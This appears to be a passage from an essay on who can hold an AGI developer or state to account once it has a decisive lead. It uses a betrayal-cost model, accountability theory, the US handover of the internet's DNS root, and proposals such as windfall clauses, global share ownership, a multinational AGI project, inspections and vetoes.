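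The figures below, invented for illustration, describe an AI company that has promised not to rush out unsafe models and to share the benefits of AGI. In the first column, the company has close competitors and is tempted to release a model too early. In the second, it has a decisive lead and is tempted to keep the benefits for itself.

| | Close competitors | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from betrayal (G) | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
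| Chance of punishment (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Cost of punishment (L) | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected cost (p × L) | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The company keeps its promise while it has close competitors, because it expects to lose twice what it would gain by breaking it. If it had a decisive lead, it would gain 500 times what it expects to lose. Better detection wouldn't solve this, because even if punishment were certain, the company would lose only 2% of what it gained.

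A decisive lead raises G because control of AGI could be worth a large part of the world economy, or military superiority. It lowers L because customers and staff would have no comparable company to move to, and a government that depended on the company's systems would hesitate to shut it down. It also lowers p because outsiders would struggle to supervise a company far ahead of them, for the reasons Rost gives about superintelligence.

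The probability p is the chance that others discover a betrayal multiplied by the chance that they punish it once they know. If the first is 90% and the second is 2%, p is only 1.8%. In the territorial cases, the problem was usually that punishment was unlikely. Apartheid, the burned Meru huts and the Bravo test were all publicly known. An AI company that publishes more about its models makes discovery more likely, but may not make punishment more likely.

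Real trustees are not this selfish, and many would keep a promise because they had made it, even when breaking it would benefit them. But outsiders can't tell which trustees would do so, and the person who made the promise may have left by the time it matters. A sincere trustee can even be harder to deter than a greedy one. If its leaders believe that billions of lives depend on their staying in charge, they will count those lives as part of G, and any fine will seem small by comparison.

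*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes accountability, which works after the fact, as when a legislature impeaches a president, from checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement before anyone can act, as a president's veto does. Threats of punishment are a form of accountability, and a decisive lead could make them useless. But a check can still work if it takes away the trustee's ability to act alone, for example because another party holds half of a key.

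These checks have to be binding before anyone has a decisive lead, while a company still needs investors, chips, staff and licences, and a government still needs allies. Rivals may also find it easier to agree at that stage, because none of them knows who will win. A company that fully intends to keep its promise gives up relatively little by making it enforceable, so outsiders could treat a refusal as some evidence that it doesn't intend to. An honest company might still refuse because rules written now may fit AGI badly. That is a reason to allow amendments, but the trustee needn't be the one who makes them.

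### Good character and the power to act

Trustees tend to offer evidence about their character. Truman cited America's conduct in two world wars, and Anthropic's founders can cite their pledge to give away 80% of their equity. Such evidence helps people choose between trustees, but the power to remove a director, refuse a licence or switch off a data centre still constrains a trustee whom people have misjudged.

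People most need evidence about character when the stakes are high, which is also when that evidence is weakest. Ruth may have repaid every £20 she ever borrowed, but that is weaker evidence of how she would handle Leo's £50,000, and much weaker evidence of how she would handle a trillion dollars. Nobody has yet held a decisive lead in AGI, so no company or government has a record of behaving well with one.

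People who have power over a trustee but lack evidence don't know when to use that power, or can't persuade others that they were right to use it, as OpenAI's directors found when they fired Sam Altman. A good arrangement would give outsiders both the evidence and the power, and keep both out of the trustee's control.

### Representatives nobody elected

Charities and campaigners, like AI companies, can speak for people who never chose them. Around 2000, after protesters had disrupted world trade talks in the name of the poor, *The Economist* asked who had elected the charity Oxfam. Montanaro takes this question seriously in *Who Elected Oxfam?* She distinguishes the people a self-appointed representative claims to speak for (its claimed constituency) from the people who can authorise it and demand an account from it (its authorising constituency). The singer Bono claimed to speak for Africans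 affected by debt and disease, but he looked to the seven million members of his campaign group, ONE, for authorisation. Where the two groups differ, Montanaro thinks we should ask whether the relationship is paternalistic, even if it does some good.

The gap between claimed and authorising constituencies is about as wide as it could be at an AI company, which claims to represent humanity but is authorised only by its directors, its shareholders and a few officials. Montanaro's thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, starts from a version of the maxim that what touches all should be decided by all.

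Montanaro defends some self-appointed representatives, including Martin Luther King, because they can speak for people whom elections leave unrepresented. But these representatives work mainly through publicity and persuasion. Oxfam can ask the World Bank to cancel a debt, for example, but the World Bank can refuse. A company with AGI would make the decision itself, so it needs much better authority than Oxfam does.

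The political theorist Michael Saward argues in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016) that a claim to represent people gains democratic legitimacy when those people accept it while free to reject it and to hear rival claims. He insists in *Making Representations* that theorists cannot accept it on their behalf, and presumably chief executives can't either. No AI company has met this standard. Where open acceptance isn't yet possible, Saward's second-best option is to favour people working to make it possible. An AI company could earn some credit by helping to build a body that could reject its claim.

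A trustee that set up a body to represent humanity would have to be careful about how it did so. Saward reports research finding that a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal Australians lacked legitimacy partly because the government had created and funded them. A "council of humanity" housed and funded by OpenAI would probably have the same problem.

If the beneficiaries can't hold a trustee to account themselves, somebody else might do it for them. Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), calls this surrogate accountability. Because weak people usually cannot punish strong ones, she argues for surrogates as a second-best, though usually worse than direct accountability. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are surrogates for humanity, as Ethiopia and Liberia tried to be for the people of South West Africa. Surrogates can also misjudge what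 the beneficiaries want. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines labour schemes in which consumers and activists in rich countries police factories on behalf of workers in poorer countries, and finds that the workers do not always welcome the results.

Under traditional theories of accountability, a self-appointed trustee has little to answer for. Grant and Keohane explain that a trustee in the usual sense answers to whoever entrusted it with power. The World Bank, for example, answers more to the governments that created and fund it than to the poor people whose lives it changes. On this view, if nobody entrusted a company with AGI, it is accountable to nobody. The alternative is to let the people affected judge it, but it is often hard to say who they are. Grant and Keohane note that this would give everyone who buys petrol a right to take part in OPEC's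 meetings. The people affected are easier to identify for AGI, because it could affect everybody, but there is no institution through which everybody could act.

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding the powerful to account in world politics: through superiors, supervising organisations, funders, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. A company with a decisive lead in AGI might no longer need funders, and it would have no peers. Its customers could not switch to a competitor. Courts and government supervisors could hold it to account only if they could still make it obey. A state with such a lead would be even less constrained, because powerful states already face little outside pressure except the disapproval of their peers and damage to their reputation. Grant and Keohane thought the United States was largely immune to both when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

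### How the United States gave up the internet's root

One powerful trustee, the US government, did eventually hand over an important technology, the domain name system. This system lets people type a name such as wikipedia.org instead of a string of numbers. At its top is the root zone file, which lists the names and addresses of every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. For years nobody could change this file without the government's approval.

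The engineer Jon Postel managed much of the internet's domain name system under government contracts. In the memo *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (RFC 1591), Postel (1994) described the managers of top-level domains as "trustees for the delegated domain". The manager of a country's domain was a trustee for both that country and the global internet community, and Postel thought it inappropriate for managers to talk about their "rights" or "ownership". Managers had to treat all applicants alike, interested parties should have some voice in choosing them, and a manager who kept doing the job badly could lose it. But the memo put no such duties on the government above them.

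In 1998 the US Commerce Department promised to hand its role in managing the internet's domain name system to the private sector by September 2000 at the latest. A new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took on the daily work, but nobody outside the government could enforce the deadline. The date passed, and in 2005 the government announced that it would keep its "historic role" in approving changes to the system's root.

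In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance, the government tried again. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible, asked ICANN to bring together the internet's users, companies and engineers to plan a handover. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- It had to strengthen the existing model, in which companies, engineers, users and governments make policy together.
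- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of the people and organisations that relied on the service.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out in advance any successor led by governments. So the trustee was choosing what kind of body could replace it, although many users were glad to keep governments out.

Replacing one unaccountable trustee with another would have achieved little. "Like all organizations, ICANN wants to achieve autonomy and strengthen itself," the internet scholar Milton Mueller warned at the time (CircleID, 2014). He wanted "countervailing forces" to keep it in check, and two years of negotiation produced some. Under new bylaws, five groups representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, ordinary users and governments can act together as the "Empowered Community" to reject ICANN's budget or remove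 its directors. Dismissing the whole board requires support from at least four of the five groups and no more than one objection. The community can enforce these rights in California's courts.

Some American politicians said the United States was giving away the internet, and four states sued to stop the handover. A federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, sixteen years after the original deadline.

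ICANN faced a serious test in 2020, when a private equity firm tried to pay more than $1.1 billion for the registry that runs .org, the domain many charities use. Charities protested, and California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse consent. The board refused two weeks later. The directors knew that the community could dismiss them, though it did not have to use that power.

AGI would be much harder to hand over. The root was useful only while the rest of the world chose to rely on it. In January 1998 Postel persuaded the operators of eight root servers to take their copy of the list from his computer instead of the official one, until a White House official made him stop. If Washington had badly abused its position, other countries could have built a rival root. G in the formula was therefore small, whereas a state with AGI might gain a great deal from it without anyone's cooperation.

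The root zone file is also public, so engineers anywhere can notice an improper change, whereas AI companies keep their most valuable weights secret. When the government's contract with ICANN lapsed, the government lost its power to approve changes. But a company that handed its weights to an international body could secretly keep a copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Finally, ICANN had by then been doing the work for eighteen years. An international body that received AGI would need to learn how to run it, perhaps in a few months and during a crisis.

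### What outsiders would get

Several proposals would give people outside the leading company or country some of the money from AGI, some of the power over it, or both.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a legally binding promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing until its annual profits reach 0.1% of world economic output, a threshold that is now more than $100 billion. The rate then rises in steps to 50% on profits above 10% of world output. The timing is good because a company would sign before it had the money. The promise is also specific enough for a court to enforce, like the Banabans' replanting contract, although somebody independent would need the right to sue. But the clause covers only money, so a company could pay everything it owed and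 still decide alone when to release a dangerous model.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting companies build AGI under government regulation and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Shareholders would get votes and a share of the profits. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise credible, the company could put data centres and weights abroad, and several countries could each hold a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages, so a large enough group could stop the company but no single country could. This is a real check on the host government because it works before any dispute reaches a court.

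Bostrom argues that the plan is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that Americans owned equally would score about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the Malawian schoolteacher would have almost nothing under either. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them.

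Owning shares may give outsiders less control than hoped. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, but its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Grant and Keohane also see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company profits at other people's expense. A Norwegian pension fund with a large stake in AGI might push for a slower race, but it might also put its dividends first.

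The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a design for a multinational AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries.

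The founders' rule is probably the more important check. MacAskill would reserve 23% of the shares for later investors, including companies, which get no votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or just over two-thirds, unless the treaty fixed its voting share separately. It would still need five other founders to agree.

MacAskill also wants physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leader would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These checks would be much harder to ignore than a UN resolution. They would protect stored weights better than a running model, though, because chips normally need unencrypted weights to run it. If American soldiers seized a working data centre, the other founders would have to trigger a kill switch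 before the soldiers could stop them.

Under Forethought's proposal, countries outside the project would have to stop training frontier models. In return they would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. If nearly every country qualified, Malawi's share of the profits would be about 0.04%. On annual profits of $1 trillion, that is $400 million, or roughly 3% of the country's economy. But Malawi would have no seat on the governing board, which is reserved for countries that supply more than 1% of the investment. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible option. The proposal does at least set a date for replacing the first arrangement, five years after AGI or 2045, whichever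 comes sooner.

**Outside inspection.** Foreign or independent inspectors could check how much computing power a developer uses, what its safety tests found, and whether the model it runs is the one it tested. Rivals have accepted such inspections before. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But model weights are harder to track than missiles because they can be carried out on a small drive. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants any American AGI project to have a team that develops ways to verify international limits, possibly including controls built into AI chips.

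Inspectors would make discovery more likely, but somebody else would still have to act on what they found. The inspectors would also need to be more reliable than some self-appointed watchdogs. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation with 5,000 tons of oil on board, and later admitted that this was a huge overestimate.

**Seats and vetoes for other states.** A seat lets a government hear the evidence and argue, but it needs a veto to stop a decision. Whether a veto restrains the trustee depends on who holds it and what it covers. The United States was the trustee of the Pacific Islands, and its Security Council veto protected it from critics. A veto held by outsiders could restrain the trustee instead. For example, the rules could let any three of ten participating states delay a release but let no state block a shutdown. One hostile government could not then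 hold up every release, and the developer could not veto the shutdown of a dangerous system.

Giving a government a vote does not give its people one. A dictator with a seat might help restrain the US or Chinese government but do nothing for the dictator's own subjects. The schoolteacher would gain more from Malawi's seat, because Malawians can vote their president out.

Each proposal has a price:

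| Proposal | Speed | Secrecy | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Almost no delay | Auditors see the accounts | Almost no added risk |
| Open global investment | Little delay, unless key-holders stop the data centres | Investors, and therefore rivals, learn more about the company's plans | Data centres abroad give thieves more targets |
| Multinational project | Six governments must agree before each major decision | Nine governments share sensitive information | More insiders, though splitting the weights helps |
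| Outside inspection | Perhaps weeks before each release | Inspectors learn technical secrets | Spies can target or pose as inspectors |
| Seats and vetoes | Possibly long delays | Foreign officials see military plans | A rival can use the delay to catch up |

Some of this delay would be useful, because a developer that has to convince foreigners that a model is safe will probably test it more thoroughly. How long it can wait depends on how close its rivals are. A developer with a year's lead can wait three weeks for inspectors, but one with a month's lead may refuse and sincerely argue that humanity would be worse off if its rival won. The rival will say the same, so inspections and vetoes are much more likely to work if they bind both developers at once.
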